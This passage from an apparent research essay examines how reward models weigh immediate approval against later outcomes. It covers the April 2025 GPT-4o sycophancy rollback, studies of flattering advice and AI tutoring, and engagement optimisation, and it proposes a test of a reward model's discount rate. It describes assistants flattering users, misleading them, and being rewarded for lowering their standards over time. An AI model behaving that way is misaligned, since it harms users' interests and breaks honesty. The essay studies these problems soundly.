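They also argue that the simulated world needn't be accurate. If its errors don't depend on what the assistant says, the assistant gains nothing by misleading the user. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, PPO training still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model did. But such errors can still lead the assistant to give bad advice. If patches always turn out fine in the simulated world, training will favour patches, however honestly the assistant describes them.

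Using the same model as both simulator and judge makes such errors harder to catch. Llama-3.1-70B can easily tell whether a television has 8K when the answer is in a product list, but it is much harder to predict whether badly stored dates will make next month's billing run skip invoices. A model that fails to predict the problem will simulate an uneventful month and then, as the judge, approve the patch. The resulting label would count as hindsight feedback but contain the same mistaken forecast as an immediate one. A developer could check for this by testing the simulator on old software faults whose later effects are on record, and by giving the judge the recorded outcome instead of a simulated one.

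## User approval and later outcomes in real use

People sometimes approve of an assistant's reply and are worse off for it later. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT partly for this reason, and experiments on personal advice and school mathematics have found similar gaps between approval and later outcomes. To calculate a discount rate from such a gap, researchers would need to know how large the later harm was, when it arrived and whether the user saw it coming, and none of the studies below recorded all three. Most of them also tested finished assistants, so they can't show how much of the gap came from a reward model.

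### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

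OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs data can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, but OpenAI didn't name it as the only cause.

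A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and the thumbs data score it 1.5 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.5. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. Measuring the implicit discount rate of such a system would require testing the combined score, because a reward model that discounts the future heavily could outweigh one that discounts it less.

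OpenAI's checks before the release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the users' initial approval. It reversed that decision within four days.

That speed is also a reason not to treat the episode as evidence of steep discounting. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, and a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth time, even if little time has passed. OpenAI published no figures comparing thumbs ratings with later outcomes for users, and the long-term satisfaction it proposed as a remedy is still a form of approval.

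### Flattering advice and the willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, that measured approval and a possible downside of it in the same people. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

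| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply style varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare participants who got the flattering version with those who got the critical one. Telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI did not significantly change either measure.

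People still preferred the flattering version. In the 2025 preprint, which covers the live chat and one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. Training a model on those ratings would make it more flattering.

The live chat compared two extreme chatbots. The critical one had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the 10% difference may come from it making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, and an apology may not have been due in some of them.

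These experiments didn't measure later outcomes, either. Participants stated their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour a few minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they did. In the live chat, flattery raised the quality rating by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale and lowered willingness to repair by 0.49. The ratio of these numbers isn't a discount factor, because no one knows what a point of willingness is worth to the user or when the benefit would come. Some of the benefit of an apology also goes to the other person, so even a patient user would like the flattering reply if they cared little about a friend's feelings.

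Many participants seem not to have noticed the flattery, since they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford (2026) reports that the models seldom told users directly that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic language instead. When one user asked about having pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model suggested that this came from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Someone who takes that for impartial advice has received a bad forecast, like the simulated customers who believed that their television had 8K, and is not choosing comfort now over a better relationship later.

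How much agreement is too much is also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the people were mostly popular Reddit commenters and professional advice columnists. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a letter in *Science* from the biologist Shaoshuai Meng, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

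### Practice scores and unaided scores

Schools allow a clearer measure of later outcomes, because a test taken without the assistant shows what a student has learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only notes and the textbook.

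*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version, reports that students using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than the control group, and students using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the tools away, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had them. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

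The practice scores ranked the two tutors correctly, but wrongly ranked GPT Base above no AI. A reward model only compares replies to the same question, as in the comparison between the two tutors, so labels based on practice scores might have favoured the hints. But labellers don't see those scores. A student who wants to finish the exercise could easily prefer the answer over the hint, and we can't tell from the experiment's scores how often that would happen.

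Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so the 17% loss seems to depend on how GPT Base presented the model to students. The result also comes from a single school, so it doesn't establish that immediate help usually causes such a loss.

### The same reply rated two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to reconsider a reply, which none of those experiments did. The user rates a conversation about, say, travel or homework after it ends, and the extension then checks the user's Gmail account for an email on the same subject. When one arrives, the extension shows the old conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently.

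Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Most ratings that changed went down. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, and accuracy fell in 20 and rose in 3. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five measures, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result if nothing had really changed and the measures were independent.

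The sample may have been even smaller than it looks, judging by the other p-values. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. The test gives exactly that p-value when four people all change in the same direction, so the 29 changes may have come from only four participants.

The interviews are more useful than the averages because they explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy before a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and needed YouTube to understand it, though that conversation wasn't among the rated ones. Both later learned something about the quality of the reply they had received, and neither had cared too little about the future when they first judged it.

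Surveying users twice can change their answers. One participant said the repeated surveys made them warier of the model's praise, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues warn that hindsight bias may explain some revisions. Most of the conversations concerned homework, and two days is too short for anyone to discover the skipped invoices in the billing job. The method could be extended to a month, though, and it collects real hindsight feedback rather than simulated feedback.

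### When engagement misleads

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when users' immediate choices are a misleading guide to their interests and when they are not. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The platform tries to maximise engagement. This serves users' interests if they spend longest on what benefits them most, but conflicts with those interests when a tempting item holds them longer than a more rewarding one. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations going by validating the client, even if this delays progress.

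A user can correct the platform by refusing the tempting item. Suppose the tempting item keeps the user on the platform for 10 minutes and the better item for 4. If the user always accepts both, the platform's best choice is to show the tempting item. To bring that item's average below 4 minutes, the user has to refuse it more than 60% of the time, and each time gives up whatever small benefit it had.

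Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the user's discount factor, γ. In a simplified case, the tempting item is worth 1 to the user and the better one 3, and the platform switches permanently after ten refusals in a row. Refusing is worthwhile only if 3γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which requires γ above about 0.90 per item. Less patient users will accept the tempting item every time, so their behaviour on the platform will look the same as that of people who really prefer it. Shirali proves that such a threshold exists in the full model, and that a signal requiring a little extra effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can lower it substantially. If a clearer signal reduced the ten refusals to two, a γ of 0.58 would be enough.

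Paid labellers don't face this trade-off, because they lose nothing by marking the frank reply as better. It applies more to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, return visits and conversation length, which come from the product's users.

Making the platform more patient wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then maximise engagement over a longer period. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change at the image-sharing site Pinterest, which began rewarding its recommender for what users did after opening a recommended image. A download or screenshot i steps later in the same session earned credit multiplied by γ^(i−1).

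The researchers looked for actions that predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones over the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted that they would. After the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen, clicking on many things often predicted the opposite. In live tests, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

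The team also penalised images that people opened and left within a second. This improved results on the home feed overall, but less frequent users became less engaged and less likely to return, which only became clear with longer measurement. Cutting the limit to half a second for those users fixed the problem.

Engineers chose this γ to give more credit to actions soon after the recommendation, so it doesn't measure how impatient Pinterest's users are. A user who returns the next week may have found the site useful, but people also return to things they wish they used less.

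### "Alignment myopia"

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) calls the general problem *alignment myopia*, meaning a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. The paper reviews evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, and in each area it compares an immediate benefit with a possible later harm. For example, AI can make specialists more productive at first, but a year-long study of cancer specialists found that their expertise gradually eroded. A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness at first but leave someone less tolerant of the friction in human friendships.

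The evidence is mixed. Denton and colleagues also cite work in which practising a difficult conversation with AI gave people more confidence in the real one, and they say that training methods aren't the only cause of the harms they describe. For example, an overworked specialist might lose expertise while using an assistant that was not trained on human preferences.

The term covers impatience, poor forecasts and the horizon cut-off. Denton and colleagues mostly describe the cut-off, since they complain that feedback ends before the effects begin, and their review does not assume that labellers are impatient.

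The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to single-session labels and proposes an optional mode trained for longer-run outcomes. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. In one example, a person keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply on any one evening, but over several weeks such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and no label on a single reply would reveal this.

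They suggest three kinds of training signal, each harder to obtain than the last. Developers could score each reply for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person see another point of view. They could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most direct but slowest method is to wait and compare whole conversations by how much people later regret them.

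Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate preference as the objective for productivity tasks, including coding. But code for the billing job can run tonight and still skip invoices next month. This suggests that the choice of objective should depend on whether a reply's consequences are visible when someone judges it, rather than on whether the subject is personal.

### Whose time preference should count

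A reward model could match the patience of its labellers, of the user at the moment of asking, or of the same user on reflection, and these can differ a lot. If the programmer plans to replace the billing system on Friday, the patch is the right choice and a labeller who prefers the repair is wrong about this user. Another user may fully understand the risk to the invoices and still want the evening free. Adults make such trade-offs all the time, and an assistant that overrides them imposes its developer's time preference.

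If the user simply hasn't foreseen the problem, nobody has to decide whose time preference the assistant should follow. The assistant can offer the patch, explain what may happen next month and let the programmer decide. This helps a short-sighted user while still respecting an impatient user's choice. It works less well for flattery, where the user may not want to hear the explanation, and it doesn't help other people who are harmed, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

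Present bias makes the user's wishes inconsistent over time. Suppose a challenge from the coach causes 6 units of discomfort immediately and 8 units of benefit later, and the user has β = 0.7 with no other discounting. A week ahead, both amounts lie in the future, so the challenge is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and the user chooses the coach. When the challenge arrives, it is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and the user switches back to the concierge. Anderson and colleagues want people to be able to override the mode at any time, which protects their autonomy but also means that the earlier choice doesn't bind them. A waiting period before switching would bind them more, but it would favor what they wanted a week ago over what they want now.

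Denton and colleagues ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon and by which values. Stating the horizon would at least make an accidental time preference explicit. They don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of long-term welfare, partly because standards of well-being vary between cultures.

Even a developer who had chosen a time horizon would struggle to measure outcomes at the end of it. Users' lives change for many reasons besides the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being between two assistants, an experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group. The result would show which assistant was better overall, but not which replies a reward model should score lower. Follow-up questions also raise privacy concerns, and the people who answer them may not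 be typical. Anderson and colleagues accept these difficulties but argue that engagement and retention also shape long-run outcomes, and that no one audits the effect.

Rewarding long-term outcomes also gives an assistant more incentive to influence people. If a developer rewards it for how satisfied the programmer is a month later, repairing the dates would raise that rating, but so would persuading the programmer that a few missing invoices are normal or that there is no need to check. An assistant trained only on the immediate score would not be rewarded for lowering the programmer's standards by the following month. The developer can check a billing system by counting the invoices instead of asking the programmer. But for a career or a friendship, much of the evidence is the person's own opinion, which months of advice may have changed. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant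 justify its pushback by the user's stated goals, but they concede that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people, and they want those audited as well.

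## A design for measuring a reward model's discount rate

A language model that has to answer "A" or "B" first computes a number, called a *logit*, for each letter. The gap between the two logits determines how likely each answer is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the formula relating this gap to the probabilities is the same one economists use for noisy human choices. Economists have to estimate the gap from many choices, but anyone with an open-weight model can read it directly. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between pairs of investments with stated average returns and risks, and calculated how much extra return each model required for extra risk.

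They measured risk aversion, but much the same method could measure patience, in a reward model as well as in a policy. The design below is a proposal, though researchers have already used most of its parts separately.

### From logits to scores

Buchanan and Foster assume that

logit gap = κ × (difference in return − β × difference in risk),

where β is the model's risk aversion and κ is how strongly its logits respond to value. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) Regressing the gaps on returns and risks gives two slopes, κ and −κβ, and dividing one by the other gives β without κ. This matters because the largest estimate of κ was about 38 times the smallest, so raw gaps from different models aren't comparable.

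A Bradley–Terry reward model converts score gaps into probabilities with the same formula, so score gaps can replace the logit gaps. A discount weight is then also a ratio of slopes, the score gained per unit of delayed benefit divided by the score gained per unit of immediate benefit.

The test should keep the prompt fixed and put the delay in the reply. Only score differences between replies to the same prompt are safe to use, because training doesn't fix the overall level of a prompt's scores. That level can still carry information. When *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of replies, all six of its main reward models got worse at picking out the most helpful replies from a large collection. A question about next year might therefore get low scores for every reply, for reasons unrelated to patience.

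The size of a gap also needs checking before anyone relies on it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that two improvements of very different importance can produce the same share of votes, and so the same gap. But *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley–Terry models can learn a good deal about how much better one reply is than another, even from labels that record only which is better. The first check is therefore whether the score rises steadily as the stated benefit grows.

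Buchanan and Foster ran six consistency checks on their 12 models. All of the models gave the higher logit to an investment with more return and less risk, and few of their choices formed cycles. But when both options were the same investment, nine models strongly favoured one answer letter over the other. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly models favoured one of the first two over the other.

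For a reward model that scores one reply at a time, the useful checks are whether a larger benefit raises the score at every delay, whether the score changes smoothly, and whether two wordings of the same reply score about the same. Checking for cycles or for the influence of a third reply is useless here, because single scores can't form a cycle and a third reply can't affect the scores of the other two.

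### Writing the replies

Suppose a programmer asks how to fix a billing job. Each test reply recommends one repair and states how many hours of work it will save, when, and with what probability, as in "This will save you 4 hours of work, 30 days from now, with a 75% chance." The replies should otherwise match in length, tone and certainty, because reward models respond to all three.

Each prompt has 60 replies, one for each combination of four benefit sizes, five delays (none, a week, a month, a year and five years) and three probabilities. With 50 prompts in each of four subjects, that makes 12,000 replies, and scoring each one takes a single pass through the reward model.

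*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used a similar grid to ask a language model about money now or later, and two of its features are worth copying. It stated delays in days where possible, so the wording changed less between a month and a year. It also multiplied both amounts by the same factor, which changes their size but not their ratio.

Fixed templates give exact control, but such stiff text is rare in reward models' training data. A language model could produce more natural text by rewriting an ordinary reply so that the benefit comes next month instead of tonight, but it would probably change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this problem in *RATE*. They added typos to film reviews only if the reviews began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but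 also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A researcher who overlooked the typo corrections would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

The remedy is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o put the vowel back, the typos stayed fixed, and the score remained at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions correctly shows no effect. The method assumes that rewriting makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, which may not be true for delays. A rewriter might add "should" when it moves a benefit to next year and leave it there when it moves the benefit back. Researchers would need to count hedges in both versions.

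The test should cover money, health, learning and software, with benefits such as dollars saved, days without pain, marks gained and hours of work saved. The units don't need to be comparable, because each weight is a ratio within one subject. Money is the least reliable subject, because interest rates affect good advice about it and models may recognise the questions. In a conversation that Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce, a chatbot identified a price list as a classic test of discount rates and said it had based its answer on how people usually respond. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but questions about back pain or database repairs look less like a known experiment.

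### The regression

For each subject, the researcher would fit

score = c + g(t) + κ × D(t) × p × b,

where b is the benefit, p its stated probability and D(t) the weight at delay t. The constant c belongs to the prompt. The term g(t) captures any effect of mentioning the delay that doesn't depend on the size of the benefit.

Comparing replies with the same prompt and delay removes c and g(t). The slope on p × b is then κD(t), and dividing it by the slope at no delay gives D(t). A fixed bonus for agreeing with the user or sounding urgent would be part of g(t), so it would not be mistaken for present bias.

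This also deals with one kind of curvature. Suppose the score rises by κ times the square root of the hours saved, and a benefit one month away has a weight of 0.75. Going from 4 hours to 9 adds κ to the score when the benefit is immediate and 0.75κ when it is a month away, so the ratio is 0.75. But if the network in effect discounts the hours before taking the square root, the ratio is 0.87.

The researcher can measure the discount by finding the probability at which an immediate benefit has the same slope as a certain benefit in a month. In both versions of the square-root example, that probability is 0.75, the true weight. The comparison only works if the reward model responds sensibly to stated probabilities, which the researcher can check with the same data.

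A reward model with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score, so the uncertainty in these estimates comes from the choice of prompts and wordings. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the prompts would show how large this uncertainty is.

### An invented result

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the analysis would work.

| Delay | Score gained per hour saved | Weight |
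|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One month | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One year | 0.45 | 0.56 |

A constant monthly factor of 0.75 fits the first month but predicts a weight of only 0.03 at one year. The simple hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) does better, but its one-year prediction of 0.20 is still too low. A quasi-hyperbolic curve with β of about 0.77 and a monthly δ of about 0.97 fits the weights at both delays.

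That match is weak evidence, since the curve has two adjustable numbers and only two weights to fit. The two-parameter hyperbolic form, (1 + at)^(−b/a), also fits exactly, with a = 10 and b = 1.2. So does a fourth form, from Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*:

D(t) = e^(−(at)^b).

In this formula, a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to the length of the delay. The curve is exponential when b is 1, but here b is about 0.28. The curves make different predictions at other delays.

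| Curve | One week | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Two-parameter hyperbolic | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Ebert and Prelec's | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The researcher could therefore fit the curves to some delays and test them on the others. Ebert and Prelec's form deserves a slightly harder test than the hyperbola because it can fit more patterns. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that Ebert and Prelec's form can describe impatience that either grows or shrinks with delay, although both forms have two parameters.

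The long delays also help to separate β from δ. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that, in models of people's choices over time, data can give a precise estimate of the product βδ while leaving β and δ each uncertain. If the invented test had used delays of only one and two months, an error of 0.05 in the two-month weight would have allowed β to be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.83. The same error in the one-year weight allows only 0.76 to 0.78.

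### When the length of the delay hardly registers

The invented reward model looks strongly present-biased, but a model that hardly responded to the length of the delay could produce the same numbers. Such a model might have learned that "now" is better than "later" but only weakly associated larger numbers of days with worse outcomes. Any delay would then reduce the benefit's effect by about a quarter, and a much longer delay would reduce it only a little more.

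Ebert and Prelec found something similar in people. Time pressure made people less sensitive to the length of a delay, while telling them to pay attention to time made them more sensitive. Greater sensitivity raised the value they placed on rewards in the near future and lowered the value they placed on distant ones, whereas more patience would have raised both. People were also less sensitive when they saw only one delay than when they could compare several, and when a reward model scores replies separately, each input usually contains only one delay.

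Adding a deadline can test whether the fitted curve measures discounting. Suppose the programmer adds that the company will shut down the billing system in six months. Hours of billing work saved a year from now would then be worth nothing, however patient the programmer is. The one-year slope should therefore fall to zero, while the one-month slope should stay well above zero. If the one-year slope is still about three-quarters of the one-month slope, as it was without the deadline (0.45 against 0.60), the curve doesn't show how the model weighs later benefits.

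The researcher should then move the shutdown to two years from now, and the one-year slope should recover. If it stays at zero, the model may score all long-term advice low whenever a user mentions a shutdown.

Swapping the order of the options can't replace this test. One of the small policies tested by Rios-Sialer and colleagues preferred the same option in either order when there was no deadline, but failed when a deadline made the later payment worthless.

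### Other controls

The remaining controls change something that should have a known effect on the scores.

| Control | Change | Expected result if the curve is real |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Swap which of two dates a reply mentions first | Same weights |
| Irrelevant delay | Add "the next release is due in 365 days" to a reply about an immediate benefit | Weight stays at 1 |
| Stated certainty | Compare a certain benefit with one whose probability is left out | Weights rise only if the model had assumed some doubt |
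| Harms | Replace hours saved with hours lost | Slopes of −0.80, −0.60 and −0.45 |
| No delay | Describe an immediate benefit that shrinks by 4% twelve times | 61% of the original slope |

Order matters most for language models that judge two replies side by side. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the gaps from the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position. In their open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one investment was clearly better, but it decided 14% of choices that involved a trade-off and 42% when the options were about equally good. A discount-rate test depends heavily on such close choices. Asking for written reasoning first increased the position effect in all four models they tried it on.

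If irrelevant delay words lower the slope, the model is reacting to the words themselves. A further check, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used for other purposes, is to score the same replies under an unrelated prompt. If the weights hardly change, they can't reflect what the benefit is worth to this user.

The certainty control can partly separate doubt from impatience. If the one-month weight rises from 0.75 to 0.90 when the reply says the benefit is certain, doubt accounted for a factor of about 0.83. Testing harms as well as benefits helps distinguish discounting from a penalty on words about the future. Discounting should make a distant harm lower the score less, whereas the penalty would lower the score for both benefits and harms.

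The no-delay control is especially important for reward models. Enke and colleagues found that confusion exaggerates present bias when economists infer it from the shape of a discount curve, but not when they delay both payments by the same amount and compare the choices. Researchers can't use that comparison when a model scores replies separately, because its input never includes the interval between the two dates. The test has to rely on the shrinking benefits instead.

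### Labellers, the starting model and selected replies

To find out where a reward model's discount curve came from, the researcher would also need curves for the labellers and for the language model that the developer trained into the reward model. The researcher can measure the language model's curve by having it choose between the same replies with a single letter, as in Buchanan and Foster's method. If the reward model's curve is closer to the language model's than to the labellers', the reward model probably inherited it from the language model, as reward models inherit some other values.

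The labellers' curve would cost the most to measure. If people's choices follow the invented slopes, distinguishing a slope of 0.60 from one of 0.45 with 80% power would take about 3,000 labels at each delay when the replies in each pair differ by one hour saved, or about 470 when they differ by four hours.

Even a close match between the reward model and its labellers wouldn't establish that the labellers are impatient. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, which a Bradley–Terry model treats as a small gap in reward. The study should therefore give some labellers more time or highlight the later benefit for them. If that raises the one-year weight, the original labels partly reflected people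 overlooking the later benefit.

Xing also gives a test of whether any single score can represent the labellers' choices. For three replies, the test adds up the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If such a score exists, the total must be zero. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the totals differed from zero by more than chance would explain.

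In one of Xing's examples, the fitted scores put reply B above reply A, although A is better and most labellers prefer it. A third reply, C, is worse than both, and most labellers agree on those pairs too. But B's advantage over C is much easier to see, and that comparison gets five times the log-odds of the other two. In the billing job, C could be doing nothing, B a patch that is obviously better than doing nothing, and A a repair whose extra benefit arrives next year.

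Finally, the researcher checks whether the curve predicts anything outside the test. A policy writes 16 ordinary replies to each of several hundred new prompts, and people who don't know the scores record the size, date and probability of each benefit in the replies. The researcher then uses the fitted regression to predict which reply best-of-n selection will pick. Selection depends on the whole score, so the prediction must include g(t).

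In the invented example, leaving g(t) aside, a patch that saves 4 hours tonight scores 3.2 and a repair that saves 5 hours in a month scores 3.0, so selection should favour the patch. If both benefits are delayed by a further year, the quasi-hyperbolic curve predicts scores of 1.8 and 2.2, so selection should favour the repair. A model that didn't discount would score the repair higher both times. The fitted curve should predict the selected replies better than a version with every weight set to 1 does, and better than length, hedging and agreement with the user do.

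### Grounds for rejecting a single rate

The invented reward model has no single discount rate, because its weights fall by 25% in the first month and then by under 3% a month. It could still have a stable discount *function*, and a developer could report β and δ instead.

Other results would count against any stable discount function. The most basic is a score that doesn't rise with the benefit or that moves erratically as the delay grows, like the choices of most policies in *Sparks of Rationality*. A researcher who sees this should not fit a curve, because the software will return a rate even when the scores follow no stable function.

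The curve also can't be read as a preference about time if the reward model fails the deadline or irrelevant-delay control, or if its results change greatly between wordings of the same delay. A close fit under one wording doesn't show that the estimate will hold under another. When Buchanan and Foster presented the investments to Llama 3.1 8B as a compact table, its estimated risk aversion fell to a sixtieth of the original value, although the equation fitted equally well both times, with an R² of 0.89. This instability isn't inevitable, since Gemma 4's estimates varied by only about 13% across three wordings.

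If the curves for health and software differ, the reward model has no general discount rate, though it may still have a stable one for each subject. Similarly, if the curves for harms and benefits differ, it may have a stable rate for each. The researcher should decide in advance how much variation is too much, for instance by requiring the one-year weight to stay within 0.1 across wordings.

A failed test could also mean that the test doesn't work. Buchanan and Foster checked their method by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B towards two known levels of risk aversion and measuring the result on new pairs. They recovered 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Those values are close, but while they state that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, the standard errors they report put both just outside. The equivalent check here is to generate artificial labels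 from a known discount curve, train a reward model on them and run the whole test on that model. If the test can't recover the known curve, its failure to find one in a commercial developer's reward model would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.
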